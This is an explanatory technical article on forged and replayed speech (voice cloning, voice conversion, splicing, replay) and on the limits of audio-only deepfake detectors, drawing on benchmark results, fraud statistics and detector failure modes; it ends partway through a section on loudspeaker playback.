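# Detecting AI-generated and replayed speech: the limits of audio-only detectors and the use of physical sensing

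## How are voices forged or replayed, and what does a detector have to decide?

Spoofed speech is speech that software has synthesised, converted or edited, or that a loudspeaker has replayed, and that someone passes off as a live human voice. Researchers call real speech, picked up by a microphone as a person speaks, bona fide speech. Synthetic voices have existed for decades, and most of them deceive nobody. Telephone menus and digital assistants use them, and speech researchers have rebuilt voices for people with motor neurone disease. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, treats the newest systems as another step in a long engineering history, except that synthetic speech now sounds natural enough that listeners may believe a person is talking.

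A spoofing detector tries to distinguish live speech from forged or replayed speech. An audio-only detector analyzes only the recording. Other designs add a physical channel, a second measurement of how the sound was produced, such as the vibration of a throat or the magnetic field of a loudspeaker. Both approaches are based on what a human body does when it speaks.

### Source and filter

Phoneticians split speech production into a source and a filter. For vowels and other voiced sounds, the source is the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. Air from the lungs pushes them apart, they snap shut, and the cycle repeats about 120 times a second in an adult man, about 200 in an adult woman, and faster in a child. That rate is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The puffs of air make a buzz that isn't yet any particular vowel, with energy at the fundamental frequency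 and its whole-number multiples.

The vocal tract, the airway from the larynx to the lips, makes it one. Like any tube of air it resonates, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. For a plain tube of length *L*, closed at the folds and open at the lips, the resonances fall at

*f*ₙ = (2*n* − 1) · *c* / 4*L*, for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …

where *c* is the speed of sound. With *c* at 350 metres a second and a tract 17.5 centimetres long, that gives 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. Phoneticians call these peaks formants. A real tract is never a plain tube, and the tongue, jaw and lips keep changing its shape, which moves the formants. In a typical man's "ee" the lowest two sit near 300 and 2,300 hertz; in his "ah" they sit near 700 and 1,100.

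The spectrum of the sound that leaves the head is *S*(*f*) = *U*(*f*) · *H*(*f*) · *R*(*f*), where *U* is the source, *H* the filter and *R* the effect of the lips radiating sound into the room. Source and filter are nearly independent, which is why a singer can change the note without changing the vowel, or the reverse. Some consonants, such as "s", don't use vocal fold vibration. The folds stay open and air rushing through a narrow gap behind the teeth makes the noise, so a sensor aimed at the throat picks up little.

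A loudspeaker has no larynx or vocal tract. A coil in a magnetic field pushes a cone, which reproduces the pressure wave that leaves a person's mouth. Synthesis software only generates a file, and nothing vibrates until someone plays it. Older synthesisers computed their output with a source-filter model, as King recounts, but most current ones learn the sound from recordings and don't explicitly model the larynx or tract.

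### Four ways to make a false recording

Text-to-speech (TTS) generates speech from written text, and King describes the standard design as a pipeline. A front end works out how to say the text, turning "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts a description of the sound, often a mel spectrogram, which charts energy over time with the frequencies spaced roughly as the ear hears them. The newest systems predict a string of audio tokens instead, much as a chatbot predicts text. A last component turns the description into a waveform. To clone a voice, the user supplies a short sample of the target speaking, and the most common method in current research needs no retraining. A fraudster can take a clip of a finance director from a company video, type "Please release the payment before noon", and get a file that sounds like the director giving the order.

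Unnatural or repeated delivery used to give synthetic speech away, but this is largely no longer true. The same text can be spoken in several ways. For example, a speaker might stress any one of the three words in "I like apples". Earlier systems learned an average of the possibilities, which often didn't match how anyone would speak. They could also produce near-identical renditions on separate occasions, which no human talker can do. Generative systems choose one plausible rendition at random, which makes them sound better, though they make occasional odd mistakes.

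Voice conversion starts from speech. An encoder extracts the words and removes as much of the speaker's identity as possible, then a decoder regenerates the utterance in the target's voice. Pitch and timing carry information about both the words and the speaker, so the separation is never clean, and traces of the original speaker can remain in the output. Some converters run fast enough for live use, so a caller can answer a victim's questions and interrupt her in her brother's voice.

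Splicing means cutting up real recordings and joining the pieces. Removing "not" from "I did not approve the transfer" reverses its meaning. For years the best commercial TTS systems also used splicing. Engineers recorded tens of hours of one actor and wrote software to pick and join fragments. In current speech editors, the user changes a word in a transcript and a model regenerates that stretch of sound, leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. A detector that gives one verdict for a ten-minute recording may then have to find half a second of fake audio.

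Replay needs no speech technology. A thief records a homeowner saying "unlock the front door" and later plays the recording from a phone to a voice-controlled lock. The recording contains the owner's real voice and is false only in implying that the owner is there now. Many other forgeries also involve replay, because a synthetic file has to be played through a loudspeaker before a smart speaker can pick it up. Travelling through the air alters the sound, and a later section reports measurements of how this affects detectors.

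Deciding whether speech is fake therefore involves two separate questions: did a person say these words, and is that person present, saying them now? A system built only to detect synthesis would correctly identify the thief's recording as human speech, and the door would open. Liveness detection checks that a live person produced the sound. It can miss real-time voice conversion, where a live person is speaking but the victim hears a different voice.

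A third question is whose voice it is. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, distinguish speaker identification, which works out who is talking, from speaker verification, which tests a claimed identity against a voice sample. Speech from a gifted human mimic is bona fide but comes from the wrong person, so catching it requires a verifier. Verifiers cannot replace spoofing detectors, however. King notes that synthetic voices that sound poor by today's standards easily fooled early verifiers, because the statistical models that generated the speech closely resembled the ones that checked it.

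### What the fraud looks like

In November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies. The Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), prosecutors say the men imitated the voices or images of executives, and of attorneys at major law firms, between 2024 and 2026. They allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* lists hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company among the victims. These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three men are pending. The phrase "voices or images"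 also leaves unclear how much of the money was taken using forged voices alone.

Scammers also target families this way, on a smaller scale. WJMX's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) describes a mother who lost $5,400 to callers using a clone of her daughter's voice.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the nearest thing to an official total. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it tagged as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to it that year. The $893 million includes other kinds of AI-related fraud besides voice cloning. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of it to investment scams. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts losses from the "distress scam", in which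 a relative's cloned voice begs for money, at just over $5 million. iTnews also reports that the bureau thinks its AI totals may be too low. Victims who never suspect a cloned voice have no reason to mention one in a complaint.

### Who controls the microphone

A bank's phone line and a smart lock may receive the same forged sentence but have very different means of checking it, because those means depend on who controls the microphone.

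When a person speaks to a device in the same room, such as a lock, a smart speaker or a bank's kiosk, the defender controls the device that records the speech. Unless the attacker has broken into it, a forgery has to arrive as sound through the air, so the attacker needs a loudspeaker close enough for the device to pick up. The device's maker can also add more microphones or other sensors to check the speech as the device records it, which is called capture-time verification.

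On a phone call, the caller controls the microphone and may be the attacker. The person or bank at the other end receives only the audio the network delivers, usually after compression has removed part of the sound. In digital injection, software feeds fake speech directly into the call, so the attacker needs no loudspeaker and no sound reaches a microphone. A sensor could detect this only if it were in the caller's device, and the recipient would need a reason to trust what that device reports.

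When a file is found later, such as a voice note in a court case or a leaked recording of a politician, whoever made it controlled how it was produced, and the examiner may not know who that was. Platforms may have recompressed the file several times. The examiner can't go back and put a sensor on the speaker's throat, so unless the recording device stored extra evidence at the time, the examiner has only the audio and whatever can be learned about the file's origin.

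### The decision and its two errors

Most detectors do not produce a yes or a no. They produce a score, say *s*, that is higher the more the speech resembles bona fide speech, and an operator picks a threshold *t*. Speech at or above *t* passes; speech below it raises an alarm. The operator can then go wrong in two ways:

- The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of fakes that pass: FAR(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | spoofed).
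- The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine speech that raises an alarm: FRR(*t*) = P(*s* < *t* | bona fide).

Raising the threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more genuine speakers, and lowering it does the reverse. If the scores for genuine and fake speech overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. King considers it a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

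Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts the same percentage of fakes as it rejects of genuine clips. If a test has 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes, and at some threshold the detector accepts 50 fakes and rejects 50 genuine clips, its EER is 5%. A lower EER is better, but the measure makes detectors look slightly better than they would in use, because researchers choose the threshold knowing which clips are fake, whereas a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in. EER also gives both errors equal weight, which few users would do. If a smart speaker can unlock a door, accepting one recording in twenty creates a burglary risk, while ignoring its owner one time in twenty is a nuisance.

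An EER also leaves out how common fakes are. Take a call centre where 1 call in 1,000 is fake, and a detector that errs 5% of the time each way. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are genuine, and it flags 5% of those, which is 4,995. Staff see 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are right: 1.9%, or about one in fifty-four. In general, with *p* as the share of fakes,

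P(fake | alarm) = *p*(1 − FAR) / [*p*(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*)FRR].

Cutting both error rates to 1% raises the share of alarms that are correct to only 9%. Cutting them to 0.1% raises it to half. If the detector instead keeps the false rejection rate at 0.1% but misses 40% of fakes, it raises about 160 alarms, of which 60 are correct. A fraud team could handle that workload.

A detector with a 5% EER can still be useful. A call that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being fake, down from 1 in 1,000. If half of the disputed recordings that reach a forensic laboratory are forged, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct, so an EER that is unworkable for the call centre can be excellent for the laboratory.

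### How well people do by ear

Many of these calls reach people who have no detector, so human hearing is a natural benchmark. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of how well people detect fake audio. In each round of an online game, players heard one English clip as often as they liked, marked it real or fake, and then saw the right answer. On average, half the rounds used real speech, and the game presented harder fakes more often than easy ones. After excluding players with fewer than five rounds, the study had 1,768 participants, 35,532 judgments and fakes from 138 TTS and voice conversion systems. The results can be compared with those from a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 participants and 13 systems.

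| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that listeners marked fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips that listeners marked real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of the reference detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Listeners' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while their accuracy on genuine speech fell by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong call this a skepticism shift. They argue that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more inclined to doubt everything they hear.

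If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as mislabelling more genuine clips, but they didn't catch more. In 2021 they called fakes "fake" 46 percentage points more often than they called genuine clips "fake"; by 2026 the gap was 35 points. This suggests that they had become less able to tell the two apart, and that their added suspicion hid the loss when the clip was fake. The results by type of generator fit this reading. Listeners caught 76.8% of fakes from one family of open systems, but they did worse on the tools a fraudster is most likely to use, catching 65.9% from the token-predicting models that now dominate open-source work and 61.3% from commercial services.

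Two of the three collections that supplied genuine clips in 2026 also did not exist in 2021, so some of the 8.6-point difference between the two games may come from recordings that sound stranger. The players were mostly young volunteers who knew that about half the clips would be fake. The game did not test how well people do without that warning, as when a parent answers a call from what sounds like a crying daughter.

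Practice helped a little. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% once they had played more than fifteen, with no further gain after about twenty. Self-described IT experts beat everyone else by about four points. Neither advantage is large enough to make screening by ear practical in the call centre. If 1 in 1,000 calls were fake, only about one in five hundred of the calls flagged by a listener with the 2026 error rates would be fake.

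The reference detector did far better than the players, at 94.5% overall, but it dropped to 83.7% on the token-predicting models and 84.7% on diffusion models, a family borrowed from image generation. Its overall score may be higher partly because the clips in the game resembled its training data. Müller and Choong trained the detector partly on public data, and the clips came largely from public collections.

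## How do audio-only detectors work, and why do they fail on unfamiliar speech?

The reference detector that outscored human listeners by more than twenty points used only the sound of each clip. Such detectors have two basic stages. The first turns the waveform into features, which are numbers that describe the sound, and the second, a classifier, turns the features into a score. King finds this design in all current systems, including those that appear to accept raw audio, because their first layers also extract features.

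### From waveform to score

A digital recording of speech is a list of pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second. Many detectors accept only clips of a fixed length, often four seconds, so software cuts longer clips and pads shorter ones with zeros. Such a detector analyzes only the first few seconds of a ten-minute call unless someone sets it up to test several segments.

Older detectors use features that engineers designed by hand. King considers constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs), now about ten years old, the most important of these in the history of spoofing detection. To compute them, software measures how much energy each frequency carries in each short frame of sound. Its filters get wider as their centre frequency rises, so that the ratio *Q* = *f*/Δ*f* stays constant. The narrow filters at the bottom can separate neighbouring harmonics of a voice, and the wide ones at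 the top can time brief events precisely. The software then takes the logarithm of the energy *E*ᵢ in each of *M* bands and applies a cosine transform:

*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ log(*E*ᵢ) · cos(π*j*(*i* + ½)/*M*), summing from *i* = 0 to *M* − 1.

Coefficients with a low *j* describe the broad outline of the spectrum, which depends heavily on the vocal tract, and those with a higher *j* describe finer ripples. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps 20 coefficients per frame and adds two sets that record how they change over time. This turns four seconds of sound, or 64,000 samples, into a grid of 60 by 126 numbers.

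Features like these can reveal an empty band at the top of the spectrum, left when software generates speech at a low sampling rate and then converts it to a higher one. They can also reveal digital silence, a run of exact zeros that a live microphone in a room would hardly ever produce. But they keep only the energy at each frequency and lose phase, the alignment of the component waves in time, so a classifier that receives CQCCs can't use even large phase errors.

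Most of the stronger recent detectors start instead from a self-supervised model, a large neural network trained on unlabelled speech before it is shown any fakes. One of the best known, wav2vec 2.0, is trained to identify masked stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. A multilingual version called XLS-R was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Its features can capture implausible transitions between sounds, as well as faint traces left by the software that generated the waveform. Which of these a detector uses depends on its later training, and King thinks the best current systems essentially detect the low-level traces.

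The classifier combines the evidence. AASIST, a widely used design from 2022, represents stretches of time and bands of frequency as points in a graph and learns how strongly to weight the links between them. It could learn that a faint buzz in one band matters only when it coincides with the start of a vowel. The original AASIST included its own feature extractor and had about 300,000 adjustable parameters in total. Researchers now often attach its classifier to wav2vec 2.0, which has about a thousand times as many parameters.

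Engineers train the combination on clips that they have labelled fake (*y* = 1) or genuine (*y* = 0). If the network gives a probability *p* that a clip is fake, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

averaged over all the clips. Nothing in this formula refers to throats or synthesis. Any regular difference between the two piles of clips will reduce the loss, including one that arose because the genuine speech came from a different studio. In use, *p* is the score to which the operator applies a threshold.

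### Checking the sound against a body

Generators change every year and human anatomy doesn't, so some researchers have tried to build detectors on anatomy. In *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?* (2022), Blue and colleagues worked backwards from speech to the shape of the vocal tract that could have produced it. The plain tube in the previous section had resonances that depended only on its length. A more realistic model joins many short tubes with cross-sectional areas *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. Where two of them meet, part of the pressure wave reflects, in the proportion

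*r*ₖ = (*A*ₖ − *A*ₖ₊₁) / (*A*ₖ + *A*ₖ₊₁).

The reflections determine the resonances, so an analyst can estimate the areas by measuring the resonances in a recording. If the estimated tract is as narrow as a drinking straw along its whole length, no person made the sound.

All of this evidence still comes from the recording. The analyst has to make assumptions about what the vocal folds, room and microphone contributed, and more than one vocal tract shape can produce nearly the same spectrum. Synthetic speech that accurately reproduces a speaker's formants will imply a plausible vocal tract, and so will an old recording of a real person.

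VoiceRadar uses physics much more loosely. Kumari, Abbasihafshejani and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceRadar*, borrow the equations for a vibrating drumhead and for the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching siren. Their system starts from an embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network produces for a clip. It treats the distinct values in the list as the radii of concentric circles, calculates drumhead frequencies for them, and combines these into a source frequency *f*ₛ for the Doppler formula

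*f*ₒ = *f*ₛ · (*c* ± *v*ₒ) / (*c* ± *v*ₛ),

where *c* is the speed of the wave and *v*ₒ and *v*ₛ are the speeds of the observer and the source. The "observed" frequency *f*ₒ then enters the training as a penalty *g*, and the network minimises *L* + γ*g*, with γ setting the strength of the penalty.

VoiceRadar is based on the idea that human speech has small irregularities of pitch and timing that synthetic speech lacks. Kumari and colleagues report that it beat existing detectors, none of which got below a 6.1% equal error rate on their collection of fakes from 12 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. The gain may be real, but despite its name, VoiceRadar doesn't transmit a signal or measure a moving object. It calculates its radii and speeds from the recording, so it can extract more from the sound but can't recover anything the microphone didn't pick up.

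### The best results of 2026

For about a decade, researchers have compared detectors through ASVspoof, a series of challenges that promote research on spoofing attacks and defences (Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each edition supplies separate clips for training and testing. The 2019 collection of synthetic and converted speech is still a common training set. Its training part has 25,380 clips, with fakes from only six generators. The 2021 edition added compressed speech, and ASVspoof 5 has more than a million clips from about 1,900 speakers and 32 spoofing tools. Another widely used test, In-the-Wild, consists of genuine speech and deepfakes of public figures that researchers collected online.

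A detector that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. AASIST has an equal error rate of 0.8% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set but 43% on In-the-Wild, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Both figures come from Speech-DF-Arena, a public leaderboard that combines 14 test sets. The system described in Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) leads the 2026 rankings with a pooled EER of 1.45%. To calculate a pooled EER, the evaluators merge the scores from all 14 sets and apply one threshold. Three commercial systems follow at 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.3%. Older research designs rank much lower, with pooled EERs of 19.6% for wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, 32.8% for plain AASIST, and 46.0% for RawNet2, which works directly from the waveform.

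Teffic-Audio's developers acknowledge that its training material includes the official training parts of some of the benchmarks. Ten of the 14 test sets belong to collections that also supplied training clips, and two of the other four come from ASVspoof 2021, which is closely related to the 2019 collection. The remaining two, In-the-Wild and SONAR, are the cleanest tests of generalisation. The detector did very well on both, with EERs of 1.3% and 0.3%, so familiarity with the benchmarks doesn't explain the whole result. However, the newest test sets date from 2024, so the result only covers generators that had existed for a year or more.

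### Eight detectors on newer voices

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors on newer speech without retraining them. They made 4,600 English and Spanish fakes with seven text-to-speech systems, all from 2025, and three voice conversion systems from 2023 to 2025. They made ten altered copies of each fake, with changes such as compression, added noise and different speeds, and compared the whole set with 3,028 genuine clips.

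| Detector | Training data | EER on unaltered fakes | EER on all fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Genuine speech (VoxCeleb) | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Mixed deepfakes | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2021 | 51.3% | 47.0% |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Wav2Vec2-DF | Mixed deepfakes | 53.9% | 55.5% |
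| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 54.4% | 57.9% |

An EER above 50% means a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. Reversing AASIST2's verdicts would have lowered its EER to about 42%. Of the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, one came first and the other did no better than chance, so recent training data did not guarantee a good score.

The hardest generator to detect was Seed-VC, a voice converter on which no detector had an EER below 41%. Sharma and Wang suggest that its output preserves many characteristics of genuine speech, which is plausible because a converter can keep much of the original speaker's timing and delivery. The results for ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verification model they adapted to flag clips far from the average of genuine speech, are consistent with this. It did fairly well on some text-to-speech systems (10.2% on GLM-TTS) but very badly on the converter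 OpenVoice v2 (62.7%).

These numbers are much worse than the leaderboard's, but the two sets of results are compatible. Sharma and Wang tested freely available detectors, some trained on clips from 2019, but not Teffic-Audio or its commercial rivals. Several of the designs they tested also do badly on Speech-DF-Arena. VoxENES is strong evidence against installing an old detector and never updating it. The closest evidence on the best current systems comes from Müller and Choong's game, where the reference detector did markedly worse on token-predicting generators than it did overall.

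### Phone lines, codecs and cleaned-up speech

Speech usually reaches a detector through a codec, software that compresses sound for transmission or storage and rebuilds it afterwards. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, built a simple classifier from 36 hand-designed measurements. Its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.5% on speech like its training data to 23.5% when the codecs differed. A second classifier, which used just four anatomical measurements, all statistics of the vocal tract's lowest formant, went from 17.0% to 22.9%. Its EER rose less but started higher, and the two classifiers performed almost equally when the codecs differed.

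Neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress and rebuild sound, can leave the same residue in a genuine voice message as in a fake, because many token-predicting speech generators use a neural codec's decoder as their last component. Researchers often can't get access to proprietary generators of this type, so some instead pass real speech through a neural codec, label the output fake and train detectors on it.

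Training detectors on codec-processed speech labelled as fake backfired in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026), which tested seven detectors on genuine and fake clips that had been run through seven neural codecs. Accuracy fell most for the detectors trained this way. On one collection, the EER of XLS-R-2B, a large detector of this type, rose from 1.0% to 51.2%. Ordinary compression such as MP3 greatly increased errors only at low bitrates. On the same collection, the detector's EER was 35.7% at 12 kilobits per second and 1.1% at 96.

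They also trained a detector, PCL-NET, to ignore the effects of codecs. During training, the network receives each clip with a compressed copy and is penalized for representing the two differently. The table compares XLS-R-2B with the version of PCL-NET trained on all seven codecs.

| Test (EER) | XLS-R-2B | PCL-NET |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, uncompressed | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019, neural codecs | 30.2% | 5.2% |
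| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| In-the-Wild, neural codecs | 27.8% | 23.4% |
| Fake-or-Real, uncompressed | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Fake-or-Real, neural codecs | 51.2% | 9.8% |
| Fakes from codec-based generators (CodecFake+) | 3.7% | 31.3% |

The last row makes it hard for anyone worried about modern fakes to agree with Abdullah, Khan and Malik that PCL-NET's balance is favourable. Codec residue is a large part of the evidence that speech came from a codec-based generator, so a detector that disregards it misses many of these fakes. But relying on the residue risks flagging honest callers, and this may soon happen more often, since King thinks neural codecs may replace older ones in internet calls. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes changing the codec instead, training it with the help of a detector so that evidence of forgery survives compression.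 This reduced errors at low bitrates, even for detectors not used in the training. It is unclear whether phone and messaging companies would adopt a codec for this reason.

Noise removal causes similar false alarms. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on genuine recordings that enhancement software had cleaned up, and it labelled 82% of them fake. Video-call software routinely does this kind of cleaning. The same detector accepted only 2% of the WaveFake collection, which Zhu and colleagues count as genuine because the words and the voice are real and only the last step, turning a spectrum back into a waveform, used a neural network. Teffic-Audio's developers use the same collection as training fakes. Which label is right depends on what the user wants to know. A fraud team needs to know whether someone said the words, but most training labels indicate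 whether a machine built the waveform.

### What detectors learn by accident

Detectors can fail on generators newer than their training data, as VoxENES shows, but they don't always. Zhu and colleagues tested their wav2vec 2.0 detector, trained on the 2019 ASVspoof training clips, on 31 datasets. It was right on 96% of clips in one collection of diffusion-generated speech and 42% in another. It was right on about 80% of clips in two multilingual sets dominated by European languages and 26% in a Japanese set. King describes research in which some detectors even missed fakes from generators in their own training data after changes as small as a new random seed.

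These erratic results are most likely due to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on incidental differences between the training classes. Researchers have found several such differences. In the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof collections, genuine clips tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than fakes, so a network can score well partly by measuring silence. In another challenge's data, the genuine and fake clips differed in loudness. King also suspects that pitch-tracking software makes more mistakes on real voices, which are more irregular, so a feature meant to describe pitch may partly reflect those mistakes.

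Poor sound quality is another shortcut. If most genuine training clips are clean studio readings, a detector can learn to treat hiss, echo or compression as signs of a fake. VoxENES allows a rough check because Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes, so any change in a detector's EER must come from how it scored them. Strong white noise cut the EER of AST-ASVspoof5 from 26.7% to 17.4% and that of RawNet2 from 51.3% to 27.9%, which means that these two detectors rated the fakes as more fake when noise was added. The EER of AASIST2 rose from 54.4% to 67.5%, so noise made fakes seem more genuine to that detector. Sharma and Wang attribute the improvements to noise affecting real and synthetic speech differently, but their test can't show this because it has no noisy genuine clips. A bank using AST-ASVspoof5 might catch more fakes on noisy phone lines but also reject more genuine customers on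 those lines.

Some detectors also depend on frequencies that people barely use to understand speech. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) removed the low frequencies from test clips and gradually raised the cut-off. The accuracy of RawNet3, which they treat as the leading detector, fell sharply only when the cut-off reached about 4,000 hertz for genuine speech and about 6,000 for fakes. The formants that distinguish vowels mostly lie below 4,000 hertz, and a traditional phone line carries only roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Other detectors may depend less on high frequencies. In VoxENES, removing everything above 4,000 hertz from the fakes raised the leading detector's EER by only about three points, whereas MP3 compression raised it from 26.7% to 48.4%.

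A detector can separate real from fake speech well and still fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose that genuine clips score above 0.8 and fakes below 0.6 in studio recordings, while on phone calls genuine clips score between 0.4 and 0.5 and fakes below 0.3. The EER is zero in both settings if each gets its own threshold, but a threshold of 0.7, chosen in the studio, would reject every genuine caller. Zhu and colleagues avoid overstating performance in this way by keeping one threshold for all 31 datasets and reporting accuracy. The leaderboard gives a rough indication of how much separate thresholds lower the EER. Whispeak, a commercial system, has an average EER of 3.0% when each test set gets its own threshold and 8.1% when all share one, though part of the gap arises because pooling gives the biggest test sets more weight.

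Testing on a second dataset is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but if both datasets take their genuine speech from the same source, a network that has learned the sound of those recordings will appear to generalise. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, audited 39 datasets and found that many take their genuine speech from the same few sources, such as the volunteer audiobook project LibriVox. They couldn't measure the overlap exactly, because many datasets' creators don't disclose which speakers or clips they used. They also found that 25 of the 39 datasets cover only one language, which leaves little material for finding out why a detector fails on Japanese.

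### How far retraining helps

Researchers have responded to these failures mostly with more varied data and larger models, and Teffic-Audio is the best evidence that this works. Its developers used a conventional design and concentrated on training, assembling about 4.6 million fake and 2.5 million genuine clips. Merging the collections of fake speech gave a pooled EER of 7.2%. Drawing clips evenly from each generator and source lowered it to 6.5%, and adding nearly two million more genuine clips lowered it to 5.4%. The largest gain came from randomly altering clips during training with noise, room echo, filtering, lost packets and nine codecs. This cut the EER to 1.5% overall, and from 13.6% to 1.4% on ASVspoof 5.

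That pattern fits the shortcut explanation. When hiss and compression occur equally often in both classes, they no longer help the network tell the classes apart, so it has to use other cues. The same training also cut plain AASIST's EER from 32.8% to 15.7% with no change to its design. Model size helps too. With this training, a 340-million-parameter version of XLS-R reached 6.1%, and a version nearly three times larger reached 4.4%. But Teffic-Audio's own network beat both with 590 million parameters, so the speech model a developer starts from also matters.

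Other groups have had similar success. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on 1.3 million varied clips and report a 33% improvement on fakes from commercial services and social media. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on speech that had passed through six phone and internet codecs with up to 20% of the packets missing, and its average EER was 0.15%. When they left three of the codecs and the heaviest packet losses out of training and tested on them, the EER was between 2.4% and 10.3%, depending on the features. Training on degraded speech therefore works very well for the kinds of degradation included in training, and fairly well for others.

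King sees a basic difficulty with relying on examples of fake speech, because people will keep inventing new ways to generate it. A program that recognises cats doesn't have this problem, since cats stay much the same. He thinks the difficulty may be avoided by one-class methods, which draw a tight boundary around genuine speech and reject everything outside it, so in principle they need no examples of future fakes. ECAPA-TDNN's results on VoxENES show that a crude version can miss converted voices entirely. A tighter boundary can wrongly reject genuine speech, which also changes as phones, codecs and noise removal change.

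Retraining therefore has to continue for as long as the detector is in use, and each round needs recent genuine speech as well as recent fakes. Even then, most alarms can be false. In the call centre from the previous section, 1 call in 1,000 is fake. If its detector missed 1.45% of fakes and flagged 1.45% of genuine calls, matching Teffic-Audio's leaderboard error rate, about one alarm in sixteen would be right. This assumes that the centre's callers and fraudsters sound like the clips in the test sets.

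## What happens when a fake voice is played through a loudspeaker?

Public test sets mostly contain fakes as unaltered files from the software that generated them. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap between laboratory scores and real use to this, because a fraudster still has to get the fake to the victim. Fraudsters often do so by playing the fake on a laptop next to a phone, so the detector receives a recording of a loudspeaker in a room. A listener might notice only a slightly worse line, but many detectors no longer flag the fake.

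### What playback does to the sound

An impulse response is what comes out of a system when a single sharp click goes in. Clap once in a stairwell, and the clatter that follows is close to the stairwell's impulse response. Speech is a stream of pressure values, and each value acts like a small click that sets off its own copy of the response, scaled to its size. The sum of these overlapping copies is the convolution of the speech *x* with the response *h*:

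(*x* ∗ *h*)(*t*) = Σₖ *h*(*k*) · *x*(*t* − *k*).

If a wall returns a single echo at half strength after 50 milliseconds, for example, the microphone picks up *x*(*t*) + 0.5 · *x*(*t* − 50 ms). A replayed file passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, with responses *h*ₗ, *h*ᵣ and *h*ₘ, and gains some background noise *n*:

*y*(*t*) = (*x* ∗ *h*ₗ ∗ *h*ᵣ ∗ *h*ₘ)(*t*) + *n*(*t*).

Convolution in time is multiplication in frequency, so the spectrum of the recording is

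*Y*(*f*) = *X*(*f*) · *H*ₗ(*f*) · *H*ᵣ(*f*) · *H*ₘ(*f*) + *N*(*f*).

The source-filter model uses the same arithmetic.

Live speech also passes through a room and a microphone, so neither is a sign of replay by itself. In *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, Neri and Virtanen (2025) model a stolen recording as passing through one room and microphone when the thief records it, and a second pair when the thief plays it. The result has double reverberation, with the echoes of one room inside the echoes of another. Clean text-to-speech audio skips the first room, so when someone plays it, it passes through one room, as a live voice does, and the loudspeaker adds the only extra term to the equation. The full equations also add up many paths through the room, because mouths and loudspeakers radiate sound differently in different directions. A device with several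 microphones may be able to measure this difference.

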